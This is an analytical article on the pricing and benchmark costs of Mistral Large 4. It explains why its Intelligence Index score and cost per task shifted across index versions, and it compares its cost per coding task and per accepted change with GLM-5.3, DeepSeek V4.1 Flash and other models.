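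The lower rates were much more likely a launch discount than batch prices, because the tracker lists them as standard. Batch prices are still possible, since Mistral generally takes 50% off when a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later, and Large 4 supports this.

If the lower preview rate was a launch discount, the release made most of it permanent. Fresh input now costs 2.9% more than it did at that rate, output costs 0.5% more, and cached input costs the same. The 50-turn run from the first section now costs 32.7 cents, compared with 64.9 cents at the preview's list prices and 32.5 cents at the lower rate.

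Large 4 costs 40% more per token than its predecessor, for both input and output. Mistral's general pricing information, written before Large 4 came out, lists Mistral Large at $0.50 for input and $1.50 for output. Large 4 is still much cheaper per token than the smaller Mistral Medium 3.5, which ModelIndex.ai lists at $1.50 and $7.50.

Medium 3.5 nevertheless costs less to run on the Intelligence Index, averaging $1.04 per task against Large 4's $2.06, according to Artificial Analysis. It must use far fewer tokens per task, so API rates alone are a poor guide to what a task will cost. Medium 3.5 also scores much lower on the index, at 5 against Large 4's 26.

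Artificial Analysis also publishes a blended price, which combines the three rates by assuming seven cached input tokens and two fresh ones for every output token. Large 4's blended price fell from 79 cents per million tokens at the preview's list rates to 40 cents. The 50-turn agent run costs only 11 cents per million tokens, because 96% of its tokens come from the cache. The blended price is useful for comparing price lists, but it greatly overstates the cost per token of a long agent run.

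### Why the preview's score fell from 38 to 25

The 63% fall is in the average cost of a task on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis replaced most of that index on 27 October, two days before Mistral released the weights. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) had reported a score of 38 for the preview on the old version. The preview scored 25 on version 5.

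The table uses Artificial Analysis's published version history to compare the weights in version 4.3.2, the last before the change, with those in version 5.0.

| Test | What the model does | Weight in 4.3.2 | Weight in 5.0 | Tasks in 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Works on long business projects | 15% | 15% | 91 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Completes workflows in simulated business apps | 5% | 5% | 657 |
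| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 10% | 5% | 100 |
| GDPval-AA | Produces office documents | 10% | removed | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes technical jobs in a command line | 10% | 10% | 66 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | | 15% | 132 |
| SciCode | Writes scientific code | 10% | removed | |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific research tasks in a command line | | 15% | 70 |
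| CritPt | Solves physics problems | 10% | 10%, new and harder set | 40 |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions or admits ignorance | 15% | 15%, revised questions | 3,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers difficult academic questions | 10% | 10%, refined set (HLE-Diamond) | 1,000 |
| AA-LCR | Reasons about long texts | 5% | removed | |

Only 35% of the index carried over unchanged: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench and half of GDP.pdf's old weight. If the preview's results on those tests stayed the same, its average on the other 65% must have dropped by 20 points (13 / 0.65) to lower the total by 13.

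The released model's results show the same pattern. Raschka, who compares models in an online gallery, breaks down its 26 points by category:

| Category (25% each) | Score | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 40.6 | All three were in the old index |
| General | 31.7 | Revised versions of two old tests |
| Coding | 18.9 | One old, one new |
| Science | 13.0 | One new, one replaced by a harder set |

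In coding, Large 4's 25% score on Terminal-Bench implies a score of about 15% on FrontierCode. The model did best on the tests Artificial Analysis kept and worst on those it added or made harder.

Other models also lost points. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated summary of a report by the French site ActuIA, twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, stayed at 58.

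Harder tests explain part of this, but perhaps not all of it. In its announcement of version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that 60% of the index now uses private test sets or withheld answers. Public tests, unlike private ones, can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. If that had happened more often with open-weight models, their old scores would have been inflated. Closed models may also simply be better at long scientific and coding tasks, which the new version weights more heavily. Artificial Analysis changed the subject matter and the secrecy of the tests at the same time, so we can't separate these explanations using the total scores.

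In either case, the preview did not lose any ability between 26 and 27 October. Artificial Analysis had tested the same model differently. At worst, the score of 38 had overstated its ability.

The points have no fixed meaning from one version to the next. AA-Briefcase, for example, contributes a rating based largely on comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a model rated 1,000 gets 25 points out of 100, which doesn't mean it completed 25% of the tasks. For comparisons over time, the company launched a separate Progress Index on the same day as version 5.

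Large 4 improved slightly between the preview and the release, from 25 to 26 when both are scored on version 5. A buyer who instead compares October's 38 with December's 26 will wrongly conclude that three more weeks of training made the model much worse.

The new version also widened the apparent gap between open-weight and closed models, though the size of the gap depends on which models count as open. Artificial Analysis says the gap grew from 3 points to 12. It ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, with 46 points, although the developer had not yet released the weights. Le Fil IA counts only models whose weights were available and says the gap grew from 12 points to 26.

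### How a test run becomes a cost per task

To calculate the cost per task, Artificial Analysis first works out the average API bill for a task in each of the nine tests. It then combines the nine averages, using the same weights as for the score:

**cost per task = w₁ × (B₁ / n₁) + w₂ × (B₂ / n₂) + … + w₉ × (B₉ / n₉)**

Here w is a test's weight, B is the API bill for running it and n is its number of tasks. The bill covers fresh input, cache reads, reasoning, answers and, according to a note on Artificial Analysis's cost chart, cache writes. The prices are either the developer's own API rates or the median across all companies that host the model.

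The weights make a large difference because the tests vary widely in size. Of the 5,156 tasks in version 5.0, 4,000 are single questions from AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. To use invented figures, if each of these questions cost 5 cents and every other task cost $2.73, the weighted average would be 0.25 × $0.05 + 0.75 × $2.73 = $2.06. A plain average over all tasks would be only 65 cents, because the 5-cent questions make up 78% of the tasks.

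In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure as a plain average, the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. The current definition includes the weights, so costs published in the summer may not be comparable with those published since, even for the same model at the same price.

The tests also use different mixes of tokens. In GDP.pdf, the model gets a task and the full text of its documents, an average of 46 pages per task, in one message, so fresh input is a large part of the cost. HLE-Diamond questions are short and the model has no tools, so nearly all of the cost is for reasoning and the answer. In AA-Briefcase, an agent can take up to 500 turns and rereads its earlier work on each one, so cached input matters far more to the cost.

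The $2.06 is not the expected cost of a coding job, because coding tests make up only 25% of the index. Tests that use agents account for 60%, but much of that is business or scientific work. The agent in the 50-turn example would reach $2.06 after about 152 turns.

Artificial Analysis can also revise a model's published cost long after the tests, without running them again, because it uses current listed prices and, as in its coding ranking, live measurements of each model's usual cache hit rate.

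### Splitting the 63%

Users complained about Large 4's high running costs from the first day, and LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called them the preview's biggest flaw. When the weights came out, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of an Intelligence Index task at $2.06 for the released model, down 63% from $5.54 for the preview.

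The new cost is 0.37 times the old one. If Artificial Analysis priced the preview at Mistral's list rates, the price cut accounts for a factor of between 0.50, the ratio for cached input, and 0.515, the ratio for fresh input. Dividing 0.37 by these gives the remaining factor:

**0.37 ≈ 0.50 × 0.74 ≈ 0.515 × 0.72**

At constant prices, then, the average bill fell by only 26% to 28%. The rest of the reduction came from the price list.

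The share of the $3.48 reduction attributed to each cause depends on which is calculated first. Halving the price saves more on the original $5.54 than on the about $4 that remains after the fall in use. Taking logarithms removes this dependence because it turns the product of the two factors into a sum, so each factor's contribution is the same in either order.

| Method | Share due to lower prices | Share due to lower use |
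|---|---|---|
| Change the prices first | 77–80% ($2.69–$2.77) | 20–23% ($0.71–$0.79) |
| Change the use first | 56–59% ($1.94–$2.06) | 41–44% ($1.42–$1.54) |
| Logarithmic scale | 67–70% | 30–33% |

On a logarithmic scale, lower API prices account for about two thirds of the fall in cost per task. Mistral's release post linked lower inference costs to "substantial gains in reasoning efficiency", but those gains would account for at most part of the remaining third.

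The 26% to 28% fall in the bill at constant prices holds for any mix of tokens, because Mistral cut all three rates by nearly the same proportion. The released model did not necessarily use 26% to 28% fewer tokens, because the mix may also have changed.

The assumption about list prices matters much more. If Artificial Analysis used the lower rates for the preview, prices barely changed between the two measurements, and the whole 63% fall came from lower use. Its methodology refers to "current prices listed by providers", but Mistral listed two sets of prices, so this doesn't show which set Artificial Analysis used.

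### The revision to $4.21

The 51% fall mentioned in the first section comes from a later revision. By early December, Artificial Analysis had lowered its cost figure for the preview to $4.21 and left the figure for the released model unchanged. Its page on Mistral gives no reason for the change.

The index's version history doesn't explain it either. Version 5.0.1, from November, only revised the grading of the physics problems, which affects scores but not the number of tokens a model uses. The last listed change to the cost calculation came in June, long before Large 4 existed, when version 4.1 began to account for cached input.

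Version 5.0.2's switch from Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 4.1 is unlikely to have caused the fall in cost per task. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, so its average cost per task would have to fall by $13.30 to lower the overall figure by $1.33. The released model's cost would probably have changed as well.

The move from version 4.3.2 to version 5.0 is also unlikely to explain the fall. The preview already had its score of 25 by 28 October, so Artificial Analysis had run it on the new tests before Mistral released the weights. Artificial Analysis therefore didn't need to compare costs between the old tests and the new ones.

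Nor can a simple switch from list prices to the lower rates explain the revision, because that would have halved the cost to $2.77.

The most plausible reason is a new estimate of the preview's cache hit rate. Artificial Analysis updated its hit rates on 26 November, and a small difference would have been enough. At the preview's list prices, the agent in the example would reach $4.21 after about 154 turns and 25 million input tokens. If the cache had missed 4% of those tokens, the bill would have been about $5.54.

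Artificial Analysis switched its coding ranking to live cache hit rates in November. If the Intelligence Index changed at the same time, the $5.54 may be based on the cache hits in one test run and the $4.21 on the preview's usual hit rate. This would also explain why the released model's cost stayed the same, if its cache had worked normally during the test. But this is an inference, and Artificial Analysis may instead have corrected an error.

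### What a preview customer saved

The revision makes it much less certain how much of the fall came from lower prices and how much from lower use. With list prices and the revised cost, the bill at constant prices fell by only 2% to 5%, so the price cut explains nearly all of the 51% fall. With the lower rates, the drop in use explains all of it.

For a customer who had paid the lower rates during the preview, the results are:

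| Preview cost | Rates Artificial Analysis used | Cost at the rates customers paid | Saving with the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.54 | List | $2.77 | 26% |
| $5.54 | Lower | $5.54 | 63% |
| $4.21 | List | $2.11 | 2% |
| $4.21 | Lower | $4.21 | 51% |

These customers therefore saved 63% per task only if Artificial Analysis used the lower rates and its first cost estimate was right.

Two other measurements help narrow the range. Mistral reports 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench, and the average time per Intelligence Index task fell by 40%, from 24.9 minutes for the preview to 15.0. That time is output tokens divided by server speed, so if the speed was the same for both versions, output also fell by 40%.

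The effect of a cut in output on the bill depends on how the model achieves the cut. The table applies both reductions to the 50-turn run at the released model's rates.

| Reduction in output | Fall in bill if the agent writes less on each turn | Fall in bill if it takes fewer turns |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 41% |
| 40% | 14% | 52% |

Even the smallest of these reductions is well above 2%, so that scenario looks unlikely unless something else made the released model more expensive to run. Savings of 26% and 51% are both consistent with these reductions. A saving of 63% is harder to reach but can't be ruled out, because cutting turns saves more in longer runs. If the agent took 150 turns instead of 250, its bill would fall by about 60%.

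Teams that used the preview can check their own invoices for a change in token use. The rates hardly changed, so any large difference in the average bill for similar jobs must come from the number or mix of tokens. Teams would need to exclude jobs run on medium, which would lower the average for a different reason, and compare enough jobs to even out the large variation between runs.

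## What rival models cost for the same work

On general tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper open-weight version of GLM-5.3, is better value than Large 4. It scores two points higher on the Intelligence Index and costs just over a quarter as much per task. Large 4 compares better on coding, where it nearly matches GLM-5.3 at about a fifth of the estimated cost, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores only slightly lower than Large 4 and is even cheaper.

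### Rates, scores and task costs

The table compares each developer's API rates. Its third column shows the cost of the 50-turn run from the first section, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens.

| Model and setting | Cached / fresh / output, $ per million | 50-turn run | Index score | Cost per index task | Date of rates (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, high | 0.07 / 0.70 / 2.10 | $0.33 | 26 | $2.06 | 4 December |
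| GLM-5.3, max | 0.26 / 1.40 / 4.40 | $1.00 | 32 | $5.01 | 1 December |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, max | 0.03 / 0.15 / 0.50 | $0.11 | 28 | $0.58 | after 27 October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, max, off-peak | 0.003 / 0.15 / 0.60 | $0.04 | about 32 (estimate) | up to $0.68 (estimate) | 19 October |
| The same at peak hours | 0.006 / 0.30 / 1.20 | $0.08 | about 32 (estimate) | up to $1.37 (estimate) | 19 October |
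| Kimi K3 | 0.30 / 3.00 / 15.00 | $1.55 | 17 on low | – | 2 December |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (closed) | 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.50 | $0.08 | about 32 (estimate) | – | 12 October |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | 0.20 / 2.00 / 10.00 | $1.03 | – | – | September |

The GLM scores and task costs come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* and *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The Flash figures are almost certainly from version 5 of the index, like Large 4's, because the two GLM models used similar numbers of input tokens in their test runs, 9.74 and 10.3 billion.

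DeepSeek's rates are from Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to other developers' models. "1017" is the checkpoint, or updated set of weights, that DeepSeek began serving under the same name and at the same price on 17 October. Its score in the table is an estimate. Artificial Analysis' *AIの独立分析* gives results for six fields of work, such as law and engineering. DeepSeek averages 41 across them, GLM-5.3 averages 40 and Claude Haiku 5.5 averages 41, so their overall scores should be similar.

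The DeepSeek task cost is an estimate that applies DeepSeek's prices to GLM-5.3's token use. Each of GLM-5.3's rates is at least 7.3 times DeepSeek's corresponding off-peak rate, so if DeepSeek used the same tokens, its bill would be at most GLM-5.3's $5.01 divided by 7.3, or 68 cents.

An agent's cost depends heavily on the discount for cached input, which is 98% at DeepSeek, 90% at Mistral and 81% at Z.ai. If Z.ai also took 90% off, the 50-turn run on GLM-5.3 would cost 66 cents instead of $1.00. At the actual discount, GLM-5.3 costs almost as much in this example as the closed Claude Sonnet 5, whose output rate is more than twice as high. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* put GLM-5.3's average task cost above Sonnet 5's, at $2.01 against $1.79, though GLM-5.3 scored 13 points higher.

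Those September figures come from version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, so they can't go in the table. When the tests changed, GLM-5.3's score fell from 45 to 32 and its cost per task rose from $2.01 to $5.01, even though its rates stayed the same. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, scored 26 on version 4.3 at 5 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. That score can't be compared with Large 4's similar score in the table, which cost about forty times as much per task. The Large 4 preview scored 38 on version 4.3 shortly before the change, so MiMo was very cheap but 12 points behind.

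Model size explains only part of the price differences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token, a third of Large 4's 49 billion, and Yotta Labs says it needs a quarter as much memory as its predecessor to cache a token. Both figures are consistent with its low prices. But GLM-5.3 also uses fewer parameters per token than Large 4, at 40 billion, and Z.ai charges at least twice as much as Mistral for every kind of token.

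### Price changes up to early December

On 4 December, Mistral charged the rates it had set at release. Z.ai charged the same for GLM-5.3 on 1 December as in September, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI charged the same for Kimi K3 on 2 December as in July. Amplifying, which tracks the prices of coding models, labelled the lower rates for the Large 4 preview a "sale price" on 12 October, which supports the view that they were a launch discount.

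DeepSeek has changed its prices more often. It quadrupled them in August, then cut them in September with V4.1 Flash. Analysts quoted in The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* put the cut at as much as 32%, which matches the drop in the price of fresh input. The price of cached input fell by 57% and that of output by only 9%. Together, the three cuts make the 50-turn run 34% cheaper.

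DeepSeek's rates also depend on the time of day. Its *Models &amp; Pricing* page defines peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which is 09:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing. An American team working ordinary office hours never pays the peak rate. In winter, a team in Paris pays it from 07:00 to 11:00, and also from 02:00 to 05:00 if it leaves its agents running overnight.

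New closed models changed the comparison in November more than new price lists did. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) briefly covers three of them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and they took most of the places on the cost-quality frontier for general tasks. Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. It scores slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and costs about 17% less per task.

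### The frontier for general tasks

A model is on the cost-quality frontier if no other model is both cheaper and better. Models on the frontier can be very different. For example, Mistral Small 4, which scores 4 points at 4 cents per task, stays on the frontier as long as no cheaper model scores higher, though few people would use it for hard tasks. A buyer who cares only about cost and score has no reason to choose a model off the frontier.

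Large 4 is off the frontier for general tasks because GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher and costs less. GLM-5.3-Flash scores 28 points at $0.58 per task, while Large 4 scores 26 at $2.06 in high mode and 23 at $1.41 in medium mode. The two-point lead over high mode may be partly chance, but even if the scores were tied, Large 4 would still cost three and a half times as much. To return to the frontier at its present score, high mode would have to cost less than $0.58 per task, a further cut of 72%.

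DeepSeek V4.1 Flash very probably beats Large 4 too. Even at peak hours, DeepSeek charges at most 57% of Mistral's rate for any kind of token, so Flash would have to use at least 1.75 times as many tokens as Large 4 to cost as much, and at least 3.5 times as many off-peak. If Flash's estimated score and cost are about right, it also pushes GLM-5.3 off the frontier, because it scores roughly the same and costs much less.

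Speed is a better argument for Large 4, which averages 15.0 minutes per task against 42.7 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Choosing Flash saves $1.48 but adds almost 28 minutes, so if someone has to wait for the result, Large 4 is worth the extra money when that person's time is worth more than $3.20 an hour. For work that runs overnight, the delay doesn't matter. The argument is weaker against DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* reports that DeepSeek averaged under seven minutes per task in September, but the tests were easier then, so that time isn't comparable with Large 4's 15 minutes.

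Large 4 scores six points lower than GLM-5.3 on the index and costs 59% less per task. Nearly all of that saving comes from Mistral's lower rates. Z.ai charges at least twice as much for every kind of token, so GLM-5.3's work on the index would have cost at most $2.51 per task at Mistral's prices. Large 4's $2.06 is at most 18% below that. On coding, Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens in total than GLM-5.3. If it had used 47% fewer of every kind on the index, GLM-5.3's work would have cost about $3.89 per task at Mistral's rates, well above the $2.51 maximum. The large token saving on coding therefore does not carry over to general work.

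The two models are closer at lower effort. GLM-5.3 on low scores 23 and takes 11.6 minutes, almost exactly the same as Large 4 on medium, but it would have to use less than half as many tokens to match Large 4's cost of $1.41.

### From coding tokens to dollars

The 8.5 million tokens that Large 4 used per coding task cost $3.39 at Artificial Analysis's blended price of 40 cents per million tokens. The same task costs 98 cents if 95% of the tokens are cached input, 4% are uncached input and 1% are output.

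The second mix is much closer to how agents work. In its run of the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.3 wrote 1.3 output tokens for every 100 input tokens, while the blend assumes 11. Its time and speed also imply a small share of output: 24.9 minutes at 80 tokens per second is about 120,000 output tokens, which cost 53 cents, or roughly a tenth of its $5.01 bill. Output would be almost half of the bill with the blend, and 13% with 95% cached and 1% output.

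Kimi K3's results on AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, are similar. In July, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $10.57 per task over 83 turns. The model's 120,000 output tokens cost $1.80 at list price, so input tokens made up about five sixths of the total.

The next table applies several mixes to the coding totals. The two DeepSeek columns are scenarios. One uses DeepSeek's lowest rates with Large 4's token count, and the other uses its highest rates with GLM-5.3's token count.

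| Cached / fresh / output, % | Large 4, 8.5 million | GLM-5.3, 16 million | DeepSeek, 8.5 million, off-peak | DeepSeek, 16 million, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 4 / 1 | $0.98 | $5.55 | $0.13 | $0.48 |
| 90 / 9 / 1 | $1.25 | $6.46 | $0.19 | $0.71 |
| 80 / 19 / 1 | $1.79 | $8.29 | $0.31 | $1.18 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 (the blend) | $3.39 | $14.43 | $0.78 | $2.95 |
| 0 / 99 / 1 | $6.07 | $22.88 | $1.31 | $4.94 |

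The order is the same in every row. DeepSeek is cheapest, Large 4 comes next and GLM-5.3 is by far the most expensive.

The cost ranking can change if one model's cache works better than another's. DeepSeek charges 50 times as much for fresh input as for cached input, and Mistral 10 times as much, so a failing cache raises a DeepSeek bill by a larger factor. The 50-turn run on DeepSeek costs 4 cents off-peak with a perfect cache and 46 cents with none, compared with 33 cents on Large 4 with a perfect cache.

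The figures in the table above are estimates from token totals. Measured costs for the same agent and harness would be better evidence.

### When fewer tokens decide the ranking

If two models use the same mix of tokens, model A is cheaper than model B when

**tokens of A / tokens of B < price per token of B / price per token of A**

Large 4 would cost less than GLM-5.3 even if it used as many tokens, because GLM-5.3 costs three times as much per token when 95% of input is cached. At 16 million tokens per task, Large 4 would cost $1.85 and GLM-5.3 $5.55. Large 4's cost advantage therefore depends little on how Mistral made the comparison. If GLM-5.3 ran at its highest reasoning level and would have needed only 9.5 million tokens one level down, it would still cost $3.30 per task, more than three times as much as Large 4.

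The token saving would have mattered more at the preview's list prices. GLM-5.3 would have cost only 1.5 times as much per token with the same mix, and 1.14 times as much with the blend, and it used almost 1.9 times as many tokens.

Large 4 costs 3.9 times as much per token as DeepSeek at peak hours and 7.8 times as much off-peak. To match DeepSeek's cost for the same work, it would have to use only 26% as many tokens at peak hours, or 13% off-peak. A 47% token saving, which leaves 53%, is far too small. At peak rates, DeepSeek would need 33 million tokens per task, about twice GLM-5.3's total, to cost as much as Large 4.

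Token use determines which model is cheaper only when their prices are similar. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Large 4 are close in price on long prompts. Once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges five times its usual Haiku rates, or $0.05 per million tokens for cached input, $0.50 for fresh input and $2.50 for output. With 95% cached input, a million tokens then cost 9 cents, compared with 12 cents for Large 4, so Large 4 would be cheaper if it needed at least 20% fewer tokens for the same work. On shorter prompts, Haiku costs less than a sixth as much per token, so Large 4 would be cheaper only if it used less than a sixth as many tokens.

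That price step can raise a bill substantially. In the 50-turn run, only the last four requests exceed 100,000 tokens, but they account for 39% of Haiku's 7.5-cent cost, which excludes any charge for writing to the cache. A harness that shortens the conversation before it reaches the threshold would avoid most of the extra cost.

### The frontier for coding agents

GLM-5.3 scored 49 on the Coding Agent Index, Large 4 scored 48 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 46. Among these three, Large 4 is on the frontier of cost and score, because DeepSeek is cheaper but scores lower and GLM-5.3 scores higher but costs more. However, Large 4 is only on the frontier because of its two-point lead over DeepSeek, which could be due to chance.

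The lead may also be out of date. Mistral's chart gives DeepSeek 31% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the command-line test that accounts for Large 4's advantage. According to Yotta Labs, DeepSeek reports 42.3% for its October checkpoint, along with shorter outputs and faster runs. If the 31% belongs to the older checkpoint and Artificial Analysis confirms the new figure, DeepSeek's index score would rise by almost four points, to about 50, and Large 4 would be off the frontier for coding as well. Developers often report better results than outside testers get, so the real gain could be smaller, but six or seven points on the test would be enough for DeepSeek to tie Large 4.

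The case for Large 4 is strongest for teams that already use GLM-5.3. They can expect to spend 73% to 82% less, depending on the mix of tokens, for a coding score one point lower on the index. GLM-5.3's extra point is worth little when it costs $457 more per 100 tasks with 95% cached input. Large 4 is also faster on general tasks, taking 15.0 minutes compared with 24.9 for GLM-5.3, and it accepts images, unlike GLM-5.3.

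A team choosing from scratch has no reason to use GLM-5.3's cost as its baseline. With 95% cached input, 100 coding tasks cost $98 on Large 4 and between $13 and $48 in the two DeepSeek scenarios. If each point of Large 4's two-point lead on the index meant one more solved task in 100, each extra success would cost $25 to $43. That equals 25 to 43 minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, so the price is reasonable if fixing a failed task takes longer. If the lead is noise, or the new checkpoint has closed it, the team would pay more without getting more tasks solved.

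DeepSeek's price advantage shrinks for customers who use another host because they don't want to send DeepSeek their code. According to Merge's price listing for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Baseten charges $0.30 per million tokens for fresh input and $1.20 for output at all hours, the same as DeepSeek's peak rates. It charges $0.03 for cached input, five times DeepSeek's peak rate. At Baseten's prices, a coding task with 95% cached input would cost 45 cents if it used 8.5 million tokens and 84 cents if it used 16 million. The second figure is only 14 cents below Large 4's, and Large 4 would be cheaper if Flash used more than about 19 million tokens.

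GitHub's Copilot Fusion, a closed product that divides work between models from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on the Coding Agent Index at half the cost per task, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 28 October. With 95% of input cached, choosing DeepSeek over Large 4 also gives up two points and saves at least half of the bill in both scenarios, so someone who finds Copilot Fusion a good trade should prefer DeepSeek in that case.

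These costs apply to customers who pay by the token. Artificial Analysis points out that many people use coding agents through a subscription. For subscribers, a cheaper task lowers the monthly bill only if it lets them move to a smaller plan, though it may let them do more before they reach a usage limit.

On price alone, DeepSeek is the better choice for routine coding, and the October checkpoint has probably strengthened its position. Large 4 is a better choice than GLM-5.3 at almost any plausible cache share. It becomes competitive with DeepSeek if a team has to run DeepSeek on a more expensive host, or finds that Large 4 solves clearly more tasks on its own repositories.

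## Success rates, human review and reports from users

A team pays for every attempt an agent makes and for the time someone spends reading the result, but it benefits only from the changes it accepts. If the team retries each task until it gets an acceptable change, and every attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is

**cost per accepted change = (model cost per attempt + review cost per attempt) / share of attempts accepted**

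Suppose an attempt costs $3 in tokens, an engineer who costs $60 an hour takes 15 minutes to review it, and the team accepts half of all attempts. Each review costs $15, five times as much as the tokens. On average, the team pays for two attempts and two reviews per accepted change, or $36.

| Change to the example | Cost per accepted change |
|---|---|
| None | $36.00 |
| Model cost falls by half | $33.00 |
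| Acceptance rises from 50% to 55% | $32.73 |
| Model becomes free | $30.00 |
| Acceptance rises from 50% to 60% | $30.00 |
| Review takes 12 minutes instead of 15 | $30.00 |

Getting five more changes accepted per 100 attempts saves slightly more money than halving the token bill. Getting ten more accepted, or shortening each review by three minutes, saves as much as a free model would.

Review accounts for even more of the cost with the open-weight models, whose attempts mostly cost less than $3. By the estimate in the previous section, a coding task on Large 4 costs 98 cents with 95% cached input, less than the cost of a minute of the engineer's time. With the same review time and acceptance rate, an accepted change would cost $31.96 on Large 4, $41.10 on GLM-5.3 and between $30.26 and $30.96 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's tokens cost less than half as much as Large 4's, but its total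 is only 3% to 5% lower. The two models would cost the same per accepted change if the team accepted about 52% or 53% of Large 4's changes and 50% of DeepSeek's.

### When a retry doesn't help

An agent that fails a task once often fails it again, so many teams will give a rejected task to a person instead. The average cost is then

**cost per task = model cost + review cost + (1 − share accepted) × cost of doing the task by hand**

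If the task takes an engineer an hour, the first example costs $3 + $15 + 0.5 × $60 = $48, which is $12 less than doing everything by hand. Each extra percentage point in the acceptance rate saves 60 cents. The agent costs more than it saves if the acceptance rate is below 30%, and that threshold would fall only to 25% if tokens were free.

Token prices affect the total cost most when nobody has to review the result. If a team merges routine updates as soon as the automated tests pass, the review cost is close to zero and the first formula becomes model cost divided by the acceptance rate. Halving the token bill then reduces the cost per accepted update as much as doubling the acceptance rate would, and almost no review cost offsets DeepSeek's price advantage.

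Most teams run the tests first, and a person reads only the changes that pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues with automated tests. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

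If that proportion held for the team in the example and 60% of attempts passed the tests, the team would review 60% of attempts and accept 30%. An accepted change would cost ($3 + 0.6 × $15) / 0.3 = $40, including $30 for review. Review would cost $30 per accepted change at any pass rate, because the engineer would read two passing changes for each one accepted. To lower that cost, the model would have to produce passing changes that engineers accept more often or can review more quickly.

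The proportion may differ for Large 4. The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they could not revise their work after feedback the way a human developer would. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Revision often costs less than a fresh attempt, but the engineer still has to read the second version.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

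FrontierCode tries to measure this kind of quality directly. Its developer, Cognition, also sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) that correct code had become the minimum and that a benchmark should test whether a maintainer would merge the change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 experienced open-source developers built tasks for the current version from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

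The prompts are deliberately incomplete. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part, and a good agent should find and fix both. Graders also look for practices that reviewers expect without having to ask for them, such as reusing existing code, following the project's conventions and writing tests that catch real bugs.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
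|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | – | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 17.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | – | 14.2% |

The figures for Large 4 and the two GLM models come from Mistral's chart, and the rest come from Cognition. Kimi K3 has 17.3% on Mistral's chart, which differs from Cognition's figure by 0.4 points. That difference is as large as Large 4's lead over DeepSeek.

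Chance could easily explain the order of the top four open-weight models. Epoch AI says a score on version 1.1 is the mean of five runs. If version 2.0 also uses five runs and has about as many tasks as Artificial Analysis's edition (132), the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2 points, even if every run is independent. Large 4 leads the other three by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Its 5.5-point lead over GLM-5.3-Flash is more likely to be real. Flash was the better buy on general tasks, but a team that wants a model to make changes to existing projects has some reason to pay more for Large 4.

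The 19.7% score differs from the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, because solutions that pass every blocking check can still lose points on other criteria. If passing solutions score between 70% and 100%, as in Artificial Analysis's edition, between 20% and 28% of Large 4's attempts passed. Cognition also reported a separate pass rate for version 1.1, and a pass rate would fit the cost formula better than the score does.

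The open-weight models DeepSeek and Kimi K3 were about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on the previous version, but they are 26 to 28 points behind on version 2.0. The new reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. The open-weight models come much closer to the best closed model on smaller changes with fewer requirements, which suggests that teams should choose a model by the size of the job.

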